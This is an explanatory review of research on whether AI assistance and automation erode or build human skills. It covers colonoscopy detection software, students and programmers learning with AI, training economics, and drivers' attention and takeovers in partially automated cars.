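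A large American study comes close to a direct test because its comparison group was in different hospitals. Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, gave computer-aided detection software to randomly chosen Veterans Health Administration hospitals. The registration record, *Computer Assisted Detection of Neoplasia During Colonoscopy Evaluation*, shows that they excluded centres that had acquired such software on their own, so most doctors in the control group had probably never worked with it.

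*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without it. The difference between the two changes is about 5 points, so weakened control groups can't explain the whole benefit of AI. They may have inflated the gain in the pooled trials, which was larger, at 8 points. But the gap could also have other explanations. For example, doctors may have left the software off or had less room to improve on a rate already above 50%.

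The American study doesn't show whether doctors get worse after losing the software, because its published comparison is between hospitals with and without the devices. Researchers could use the study's design to test this by switching the software off for a few weeks at half of the 42 facilities and comparing the results with those of the hospitals that never had it.

### Three years at a Japanese hospital

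*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre put detection software in half of its colonoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms, so doctors kept working both with and without AI. The researchers matched patients from the two kinds of room on their recorded characteristics, which left 4,712 colonoscopies for analysis. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

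The researchers tracked performance over time with a cumulative sum, a running total of how far a doctor's results depart from a set standard. A lasting improvement or decline shows up as a bend in the graph of this total. They found no decline in performance on colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors whose ADR was at least 25% before the software arrived got better at working without it, while those who started below 25% did not change significantly.

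A doctor could plausibly learn from the software when it marks growths they had overlooked. The study can't show that this happened, because it did not include a group of doctors who never used AI. Over three years, doctors may improve for many reasons, and that improvement could hide some loss of skill. Okumura and colleagues also reported the trend after the software arrived, so their study is a better test of gradual loss of skill than of a sudden drop like the one in Poland. The *Endoscopy* editorial adds that the research team included developers of the software, who had an interest in the result, and that a single centre may not be typical.

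In a published exchange about the study, Henry and East (2026) pointed out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that doctors had found more of the serious growths in the rooms without AI. High-grade adenomas, whose cells look the most abnormal, made up 4.6% without the software and 3.0% with it. The figures for invasive cancer were 1.8% and 0.7%. They suspected that the software distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths.

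*Reply to Henry and East* (2026), by the Japanese team, gives the underlying numbers. Doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas and 31 cancers without AI, and 72 and 16 with it. Each group had 2,356 patients, so the rate of high-grade adenomas was nearly the same. The percentages in the letter don't match these counts if they are percentages of patients. They may be percentages of all the growths doctors found, in which case software that found extra small growths would have lowered them automatically.

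The gap in cancers remains, and in groups of equal size it would arise by chance only about one time in 25. The Japanese team think the patients differed in ways the matching missed. They note that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, large enough that software designed to catch small, subtle growths should have made little difference. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out distraction, because a distracted doctor can miss something large. The team also suggest that doctors did well without AI because of what they had learned from it, and concede that their study design made the two effects hard to separate.

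### What happened when Norwegian clinics removed the software

In the Polish and Japanese studies, doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing AI altogether. Thirteen Norwegian doctors at three clinics did one series of colonoscopies before they had the software, a second with it and a third after its removal. Six were experienced, having each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies. Mori also worked on the Polish study, so the conflicting results do not come from rival research groups.

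The Norwegian team measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, whether or not it is an adenoma. For the experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. None of the changes was statistically significant. Between the first and last series, the share fell for three of the six doctors and rose for the other three. One dropped from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another went from 14.3% to 27.7%, though the second figure comes from only 47 colonoscopies.

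| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 6 experienced (and 7 less so) |
| When they worked without AI | On AI-off days, while using it on others | In rooms without AI, while using it in others | After the clinic had removed it |
| Measure | At least one adenoma | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
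| Result without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline over three years | 28.3% before, 27.2% after (experienced doctors) |

The Norwegian result is reassuring but does not refute the Polish one. Its odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, the lower end of that interval corresponds to about 23%, so the data are compatible with a fall of around 5 percentage points. Since the number of advanced adenomas held steady in Poland, the growths doctors missed there may have been mostly small. A study that ignores polyps under 5 millimetres could miss the same effect.

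Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI every week, while the Norwegians had stopped. If switching between working with and without AI makes doctors less attentive, the effect might disappear after they have worked alone for a while. The Polish doctors would then have been putting in less effort rather than losing ability. But the two studies also used different software and had different patients, which might explain the different results. The experienced Norwegians also did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough for its removal to matter.

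Even a temporary effect would matter to a hospital. Many clinics will have the software in only some rooms, or will lose it for a day when a computer fails, so their doctors will be in the Polish doctors' position more often than the Norwegians'.

### Other specialties

There is very little comparable evidence outside colonoscopy. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) searched four databases in July and August 2026 for research on how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, including how well they work alone after using it. The search found only the Polish study on that last question. Sánchez classed its result as a "signal", a finding from a single study or a weak design that still needs testing. The review may have missed other relevant studies, because one person chose which to include and the search didn't find the Japanese or Norwegian work.

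Most large trials in other fields have not tested whether doctors get worse when the AI is taken away. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial of more than 100,000 women that compared AI-supported mammogram reading with the usual reading by two radiologists. The trial measured how many cancers each method caught, so it can't show whether radiologists who had grown used to the AI would read worse without it. Experiments in which radiologists receive wrong advice from a system can't show this either, because they test radiologists while they can see the advice.

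The colonoscopy results probably apply best to other work in which a doctor searches an image for something small, such as reading mammograms, although a radiologist can go back to a still image, while a doctor doing a colonoscopy sees each stretch of bowel only briefly. The evidence is thinner for skills that involve more interpretation. *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use*, a conference abstract from Montreal by Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026), is about judging a polyp's type by eye, and according to its title, performance improved over time with computer assistance.

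None of this work involved doctors who use an LLM to help form a diagnosis. They rely on the AI to weigh symptoms and test results rather than to spot a shape on a screen. The pilots who could still fly by hand but struggled to navigate without a computer give some reason to expect that doctors would lose this kind of reasoning sooner than the ability to spot shapes. Sánchez's search found no study that tested this in doctors.

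## Do beginners still learn the work when AI does part of it?

The experienced doctors in the colonoscopy studies had learned to find growths before they had the software, but a trainee who starts today may use it from the first week. If that trainee never learns to search the bowel without it, this is called never-skilling, and it is harder to notice and repair than deskilling.

An expert whose skills have faded still has earlier knowledge to build on, as some of the Finnish accountants did. A beginner needs the full training, perhaps at a point in their career when nobody offers it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which trainees' detection rates during training predicted their rates afterwards and improved little once training had ended.

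Never-skilling is easy to miss because a beginner with AI can look better than a more experienced colleague without it. *Effect of real-time computer-aided polyp detection system (ENDO-AID) on adenoma detection* (Lau, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial at a Hong Kong hospital in which patients were randomly assigned to colonoscopies with or without detection software, all done by trainees. Trainees who had done fewer than 200 colonoscopies found an adenoma in 60.0% of patients with the software, while those who had done 200 to 500 found one in 45.5% of patients without it.

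### Experiments with pupils, programmers and students

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of chatbots in mathematics lessons. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised with a plain chatbot that worked like ChatGPT. Others used a tutoring version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and a third group had no chatbot.

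An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students did 48% better in practice with the plain chatbot, and 127% better with the tutoring chatbot, than students who had neither. When the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had used the plain one did 17% worse than those who had never had one. The tutoring chatbot largely avoided this harm, but its users did no better on their own than students who had never had a chatbot. Practice results were therefore a poor measure of learning with either chatbot.

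*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied something closer to learning on the job. It recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used the programming language Python every week but did not know Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for handling several tasks at once. Each engineer built two features with Trio, and half could ask an AI assistant that could write the correct code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

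The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who had coded by hand averaged 67%. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary by the AI company that supported the research, describes the AI group's score as "17% lower". The gap is 17 percentage points, which makes the AI group's average about 25% lower. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

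The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. Engineers without AI had run into more errors, including some from misunderstanding Trio, and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin suspect that this taught the engineers to debug. If so, the assistant made the task easier by sparing its users the errors they would have learned most from.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did.

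| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | Below 40% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | Below 40% |
| Had it check the code and fix errors | 4 | Below 40% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 65% or more |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 65% or more |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% or more |

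People who used the assistant to understand Trio scored about as well as those who had no assistant. The seven who asked only about concepts were also the second-fastest group, after those who delegated everything. These groups are tiny, though, and people chose their own approach. An engineer who asks how a library works may be more curious, or better prepared, than one who asks for the finished code.

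The engineers took the quiz minutes after the task, so the trial can't show whether the gap would last. Those who used AI might have caught up after a month of working with Trio. However, the trial used a sidebar assistant that responded only when prompted, and Anthropic expects newer tools that write and run whole programs to have a larger effect on learning.

### Students who learned more with AI

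*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite with 211 American undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half the sessions allowed AI. All students then took a test without AI. A week later they took another test and wrote a second essay, also without AI.

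Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead of the others, who averaged 50.0%, and graders rated their unaided essays somewhat higher too. The week's delay makes this better evidence of learning than a quiz taken straight after the task.

Differences in design could explain much of the conflict with the programming trial. Shen and Tamkin encouraged the engineers to work as fast as possible, so they could use any effort the AI saved to finish early. The undergraduates had a fixed block of time, and their pay depended on how well they did. Those with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes also tested knowledge of a topic, which the students could pick up by reading while the chatbot helped with the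 essay. The engineers' quiz tested the skills needed for work the assistant had been doing for them.

That second explanation is incomplete, because the undergraduates who had used AI also wrote better essays without it. How they used it probably also mattered. Contractor and Reyes read the students' ChatGPT logs and found that 61% of AI users worked with the chatbot, mainly by asking it to explain things, while 9% had it do the work and 27% did both. Those who had it do the work handed in better first essays, but a week later they no longer had an advantage. As in the programming trial, participants chose how to use the AI.

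AI can also improve people's work without changing how much they learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which ChatGPT improved the essays of 117 participants but made no detectable difference to what they learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), researchers varied the price of AI hints in a logic-puzzle game. People's scores without AI improved by 1.95 points when no hints had been available, 1.66 when hints had been expensive and 1.32 when they had been cheap. This order is consistent with easy help slowing learning, but a gap as large as the one between the no-hint and cheap-hint groups would arise by chance almost one time in ten.

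How much people learn from working with AI may also depend on what they already know. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better unassisted work after using an AI drafting tool, while junior ones did not. Senior lawyers can see why the tool's wording is better than their own, but junior lawyers may accept it without seeing why.

### Do trainee doctors learn to work without the software?

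Most trials with trainee doctors have measured only how well they perform while using AI. In the Hong Kong trial by Lau and colleagues, 22 trainees examined 766 patients and found an adenoma in 57.5% of those examined with the software and 44.5% of those examined without it, a large gain for the patients. But the trial randomised patients, not trainees, so every trainee worked both with and without the software, and no group learned without AI.

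The gain also came from smaller growths. Trainees found advanced adenomas in 8.3% of patients with the software and 10.0% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. They removed tissue that turned out not to be an adenoma or a similar growth in 52.1% of patients with the software and 35.0% without. An experienced doctor decides which spots to remove, and a trainee who removes every spot the software marks may get little practice at that decision.

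Altal and colleagues pooled this trial with four others. The five trials covered 3,158 patients, and the doctors ranged from complete novices to independent practitioners with up to 2,000 colonoscopies. The software raised the ADR by about 7 percentage points. None of the trials tested the doctors afterwards without it, and Altal and colleagues call the effect on later unaided work the most important question these trials leave open.

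One small study measured unaided work after training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it. Training required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, and the study covered the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor did afterwards without AI. The AI-trained doctors had an adenoma detection rate of 35.5%, against 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are growths without a stalk (12.5% against 7.1%).

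This is the opposite of never-skilling. Orzeszko and colleagues think the doctors learned to inspect the bowel more thoroughly because they saw frequent alerts during training. Those doctors did take longer to withdraw the camera, about nine minutes compared with eight, though this time was missing from the records of 38% of patients.

The result is less certain than the 6,000 patients make it look, because the study compared two training methods with only three doctors each and didn't assign the doctors at random. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' adenoma detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so one unusually good or careless doctor could account for much of a 5-point gap. The researchers also excluded any colonoscopies the doctors did with AI after training, so the AI-trained group may still have been using it on other patients. The study is a reason to doubt that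 detection software ruins trainees' skills, but it is weak evidence that the software improves them.

*Upskilling or deskilling?*, a radiology study by Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), could not fully answer the question in its title. Eight residents at an Italian hospital scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays, using a scale from 0 to 18. They scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with the AI's scores available at the click of a button and 50 with those scores always displayed. With more support, they made smaller errors and agreed with each other more. When they had a choice, they asked for the AI's scores 70% of the time.

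Savardi and colleagues judged the risk of deskilling by what residents did when the AI was wrong. They had set 2 points as the largest acceptable error. When the AI's error was somewhat larger than that, the residents' errors grew with it. They stopped following the AI only when it was off by more than about 3 points, and their own average error then levelled off at just under 3. The researchers call this resilience, which is reassuring about gross mistakes but less so about moderate ones, which look more plausible. The residents could see the AI's score, and nobody tested later whether they had become better or worse at scoring X-rays alone.

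*Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes a more encouraging experiment in which 12 residents, split into three groups, learned to assess breast ultrasound images. After training, those who had learned with computer-aided diagnosis averaged 52 points, compared with 54 for those taught face to face by an expert and 38 for those who had studied alone. This supports using AI to teach residents who would otherwise have no teacher, although the trial was very small.

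*The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* (2025) reports a trial in which 64 junior eye doctors tried to build an AI program that identifies cataracts. In the main two-week project, 87.5% of the doctors with ChatGPT finished, compared with 25.0% of those without. After a two-week break from ChatGPT, 41.2% of the doctors who had finished could manage such a project without it. Some had evidently learned a good deal, but finishing with ChatGPT did not reliably show that a doctor could do the work alone. The trial measured technical research skills, so it has little bearing on whether a young doctor learns to recognise a cataract in a patient.

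### Should medical students use chatbots?

Doctors disagree about whether medical students and residents should consult AI while they are still learning to reason through a case. On one side, BMJ warned in 2026 against letting AI "steal your first thought," and Glaucoma Today's *AI and the Making of an Ophthalmologist* makes a similar point about trainees whose cases arrive with an interpretation attached. Trainees often learn from their own first reading of a case, even a wrong one, and a student who sees the chatbot's diagnosis first doesn't find out what they would have missed.

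The sceptics also worry about safety. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review of AI in ultrasound, argues that trainees who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI may never learn to tell when it is wrong. The review acknowledges there is no direct evidence of deskilling among ultrasound operators. Radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance* had similar fears for residents' diagnostic intuition, but mostly described deskilling as a future worry rather than something they had seen.

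Supporters argue that AI can help where teaching is scarce. Savardi and colleagues note that understaffed departments often have no time to discuss cases with residents, and suggest AI as an extra tutor available at any hour. A chatbot can also answer basic questions that a student would be embarrassed to ask a consultant. The undergraduate experiment lends this some support, since students most often used AI to explain concepts, and they learned more.

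Much of the disagreement depends on how students use AI when unsupervised. Only 9% of the AI users in that experiment had the chatbot do the work for them, but in one of Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments, most participants with a chatbot said they used it mainly to get answers. A medical student has reason to avoid handing the work to a chatbot when preparing for an exam, but also has reason to ask it for answers when six patient notes are due by evening. None of these experiments tested medical students on diagnosis, so they can't show which habit would be more common on a ward. A student could work out a diagnosis before opening the chatbot, but may not have time on a busy ward.

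### Who pays for a beginner's training?

Even if AI turns out to be a good teacher, beginners need an employer willing to train them. Training is risky for the employer because a rival can hire the junior as soon as they become useful. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains that firms get around this by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learn. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review, which covers the junior's salary and helps pay for the training. If software does the review for almost nothing, the junior's work no longer brings in that money.

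*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this mathematically. The model assumes that the junior can't afford to pay for training up front and can't credibly promise to pay later, as Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains. The firm therefore spreads the teaching out and profits from the junior's work in the meantime. AI takes over the simple tasks, so a junior must know more before they are worth anything to the firm. It can also make a fully trained lawyer more productive, which gives the junior more to learn and the firm more to gain.

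The outcome depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If this ratio is above the mathematical constant e, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. If it is lower, training gets shorter and may stop being worthwhile.

A simplified version of the model helps to explain why the threshold is e. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces Y a year, and both sides discount future income at a rate r. Training lasts T years, during which the firm keeps everything the junior produces. At any time t, the junior could leave and produce y(t) a year with what they have learned so far. To stop them leaving, the firm holds back enough knowledge to make finishing the training just as attractive:

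y(t) = Ye^(−r(T − t))

The junior's work is then worth YTe^(−rT) to the firm at the outset. This value is highest when T = 1/r, so the firm immediately teaches the junior enough to produce Y/e, about 37% of a trained lawyer's output, and teaches the rest gradually.

Suppose AI alone can produce A a year at almost no cost, so nobody will pay for a junior who produces less. If A is below Y/e, the firm's plan doesn't change, because the junior already starts above A. If A is higher, the firm has to bring the junior up to A at once. That leaves it less knowledge to trade for work, so training shrinks to ln(Y/A)/r years. The results below use invented values of Y = 100 and r = 0.2.

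| AI's output alone (A) | Ratio (Y/A) | Length of training | Value of the junior's work to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 or less | about 2.7 or more | 5 years | 184 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 3.5 years | 173 |
| 80 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | 89 |
| 95 | 1.05 | 0.3 years | 24 |

In this version, falling just below e costs the firm little. The value halves only when AI alone produces about four-fifths as much as a trained lawyer. But partners' teaching time also costs money, so a firm could stop hiring juniors well before the value reaches zero. If AI also doubled Y, the firm could keep training as before even with A at 70.

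The model fits a law firm better than a hospital, since governments pay for part of many doctors' specialist training. It is also hard to apply to any real firm, because nobody has a good measure of what AI would produce there on its own. In the model, AI only competes for the junior's work, though it could also make teaching cheaper.

Firms could keep hiring just as many beginners and still pass on less knowledge, according to *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025). In Ide's model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Novices start out identical and without savings, and each one ends up as skilled as the expert they worked for. Machines do some routine tasks better than novices but can't do every routine task.

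When machines take over more of these tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. The displaced novices go to work for weaker experts, who can now afford to hire them. Output rises at once because machines have replaced slower human work. But more of the next generation learns from weaker experts, so the best methods spread more slowly and growth can fall. Novices would pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no money and their wages can't go below zero.

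Automation can also have the opposite effect if it saves the best experts enough supervision time to take on more projects and train more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, because several studies have found that junior workers' employment has fared worse in the occupations most exposed to AI. Those studies don't show whom the juniors ended up learning from. So far there are only anecdotes of graduates going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Ide calls for research that follows young workers from one employer and mentor to the next.

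## What happens to drivers when the car does most of the driving?

Drivers pay less attention once they are used to a car that steers itself, and they tend to be clumsy when they first take back control. Almost nothing is known about whether they also become worse drivers over the years. A clinic can look up a doctor's adenoma detection rate from before it bought AI software, but most drivers never take another test after getting their licence, so there is no such record of how well they drive without help. Researchers have mostly studied what drivers do while the system is on or in the first few minutes after it switches off.

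### A month in a car that steers itself

The best-known study of partial automation comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The researchers lent people a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks and filmed them driving. Volvo designed the car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, for drivers who keep at least one hand on the wheel, and it warns them if they let go for too long.

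IIHS later corrected its results because the researchers had made errors in coding the video. A notice at the top of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) gives the new figures. After a month with Pilot Assist, the ten Volvo drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The article below the notice still gives the old figures (more than 2 and 12 times).

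Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from these ten drivers and 19 others in *Rinse and repeat*. Based on their results, the notice seems to mix up two comparisons. In the last two weeks, the odds of having both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist were 17 times as high as in manual driving, and between 9 and 10 times as high as in the same drivers' first two weeks with Pilot Assist.

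Either way, the increase started from a very low base. The ten drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their Pilot Assist time in the first fortnight and 6.2% in the second. The second fortnight's footage includes only about an hour of Pilot Assist driving in total, so the famous figure is based on less than four minutes of hands-free driving.

The threefold rise in disengagement also looks different when compared with manual driving. Reagan and colleagues measured the share of time drivers spent handling a phone, a screen, food or other objects. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the trial, which split the drivers into three groups.

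| Time spent handling objects or screens | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either update (the original 10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Between the updates (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

The original ten drivers were unusually careful with Pilot Assist at first, but by the end they were about as distracted with it as without it. The next ten were much more distracted with it, although they used it for only about 36 minutes in the second fortnight. They kept their hands on the wheel almost all the time, even while they ate, groomed themselves or reached for things, so a sensor that only checks for hands on the wheel would not have detected these distractions.

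The last nine drivers were distracted from the start. By then the automated steering worked on more stretches of road, which may have made them trust it sooner. But these drivers also spent more than twice as long on the road as either of the other groups, and their training had stressed the system's benefits instead of its limits. Any of these differences could explain the result.

### A longer trial with calmer results

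In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) followed people who were new to partial automation as they commuted for six to eight weeks in a research car with a Level 2 system. The researchers tested the drivers' attention before and after this period on two stretches of highway, with the system on and off.

In the first test, drivers paid more attention to the road with the automation on than when they drove manually. After the weeks of practice, they paid less attention on the easier stretch of highway with the automation on than they had at first, though recordings of their brain activity showed no matching decline. During the commutes, they used the system more than 70% of the time, but less when driving was demanding. They also set off more of its warnings as the weeks went by.

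Drivers did more things unrelated to driving over time, but the increase was similar with and without automation. Strayer and colleagues concluded that relying on the system may not have caused the increase. People may have relaxed as they got used to an unfamiliar car full of cameras. The Volvo trial gives this some support, since two of its three groups also became more distracted when driving manually.

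In all of these trials, drivers' early caution wore off within weeks. The results differ on whether automation makes people more distracted than they would otherwise be, which probably depends on the car and the road. The trials measured attention, so even the worst results in the Volvo trial don't show that anyone had become a worse driver.

### What driver-monitoring cameras miss

Many carmakers now point a camera at the driver's face. Software estimates where the driver is looking and sounds an alert if they look away for too long. Two fatal crashes in 2024 exposed weaknesses in how Ford had set up this monitoring for BlueCruise, its Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways.

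The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious crashes in the United States, reconstructed both in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 miles an hour hit a stationary car and killed that car's driver. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver alternated between looking at the dashboard screen (for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and glancing at the road (for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds). The glances at the road were too short for the driver to recognise the danger, but each one reset the camera system's timer, so the system never sounded an alert. The driver in front of the Ford had seen the stationary car in time and swerved around it.

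The second crash, in Philadelphia, killed two people. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol or drugs, was going 72 mph in a 45 mph zone and had probably been using a phone. The investigators tested the system and found that it could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

Ford could fix part of this by adding up glances over a longer period instead of restarting the timer each time. The United States has no performance standard that would require it to. The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates new cars for safety, and IIHS already run stricter tests, and the NTSB has called for an American standard.

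A camera can at best keep a driver's eyes on the road. It cannot easily detect whether the driver is thinking about the road, and the airline pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator often let their minds wander while the autopilot flew. If attentive watching helps preserve a skill, as the pilots' results hinted, a good monitoring system might protect drivers' ability to spot hazards as well as prevent crashes, but it would not preserve their steering skills. No study covered here tested either idea.

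### Tesla and the American regulator

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, has spent years investigating whether Tesla does enough to keep drivers attentive. In 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to improve how Autopilot checks on the driver. *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NBC News has since found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos can't show how common this is, because they include only cases that people chose to film and post. A congressman has asked NHTSA whether it has tested what happens when drivers try to fool the camera that monitors them by covering it or wearing sunglasses or a hat.

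NHTSA has two open investigations into Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is still Level 2. One began in October 2025 after more than 50 reports of traffic violations. It covers 2.9 million cars and is mainly about what the software does. The other bears more directly on the driver. Its preliminary stage ended on 18 March 2026, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026). The next stage, an engineering analysis, examines whether the car detects when fog or glare has impaired its view and alerts the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). It covers 3.2 million cars.

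In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on federal filings that list one of the two systems as switched on. The public versions of the filings are redacted, and having the system on does not prove that it or an inattentive driver caused the crash.

Crash counts are also a poor way to compare carmakers. Tesla accounts for 2,439, or about 85%, of the reported incidents involving Level 2 systems in the federal database between July 2021 and December 2025. But its cars automatically send the company data when they crash, whereas Ford learned of one of the two BlueCruise crashes from a message board post. The NTSB therefore thinks the database misses many crashes in other makes.

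### Taking back control

When a Level 3 car issues a takeover request, the driver has to notice it, put down anything they are holding and get their hands and feet to the controls. They must look at the road and the mirrors, work out what is happening, switch the automation off and drive on smoothly, perhaps around whatever the car couldn't handle.

Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the car's request to take over until the driver switches the automation off by steering, braking or pressing a button. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 129 studies in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, though individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent, when they are not holding anything, and when the car combines a visual signal with sound or vibration.

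A quick takeover is not necessarily safe, because a driver can press the button in two seconds without knowing that a motorcycle is alongside. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues cite research on real roads in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to return to watching the road as they would in normal manual driving.

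*How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future* (Burnett, Large and Salanitri, 2019) reports a University of Nottingham study of how takeovers change with practice. In a simulator, 49 experienced drivers made the same half-hour commute on five consecutive days. They drove part of the way themselves and could let the car drive the rest. They brought their own things to do. More than 80% used a smartphone, and some fell asleep. The drivers spent about 70% of the automated time looking at what they had brought on the first day, and more than 80% by the fifth.

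On the fourth day, the car ran into thick fog and gave only 10 seconds' warning before handing back control. On four other days, it gave 60 seconds' warning.

| Routine handover with 60 seconds' warning | First day | Fifth day |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until both hands were on the wheel | 16 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Drivers still using a phone, book or other item after the warning | 14 of 49 | 17 of 49 |
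| Drivers looking at the road when they took control | 22 of 49 | 39 of 49 |
| Drivers visibly startled by the handover | 26 of 49 | 6 of 49 |

The drivers became more casual about getting ready but better at the handover. Their steering in the first ten seconds after taking over was worst on the first day and improved significantly over the week. Some had learned to use the warning as a timer, staying on their phones and looking up just before they had to drive, which works as long as the warning always lasts a minute.

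They coped with the emergency fairly well. Most still accelerated first, but a fifth braked first, which almost nobody did on the other days. Their lane-keeping was the steadiest of the week, although their position in the lane varied by about 13 centimetres more than when they drove manually earlier that day. The drivers had to steer through fog, but there was no vehicle ahead and nothing to avoid.

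The design of the car's messages also affected whether drivers checked their mirrors. Some drivers were prompted to check for hazards before taking over, while others were only told to take control. In the emergency, 36% of the first group checked both side mirrors. In the second group, nobody checked the right-hand mirror and about 4% checked the left.

Results from real cars are somewhat better than those from simulators. Pipkorn and colleagues had 17 Volvo employees play a game on a tablet while a hidden driver in the back seat made the car appear to drive itself. When the car was 9 to 11 seconds from a row of traffic cones, it signalled them to take over. All of them took over well before the cones, and nobody crashed. They started steering no later than when driving manually, although they drove slightly faster and accelerated a little harder.

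The conditions were easy for the drivers, who had practised and were travelling at about 70 kilometres an hour, with no automated stretch longer than 14 minutes. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2025), a test-track study with 50-minute drives, cites earlier work in which drivers became sleepy and less vigilant after as little as 15 minutes of automation.

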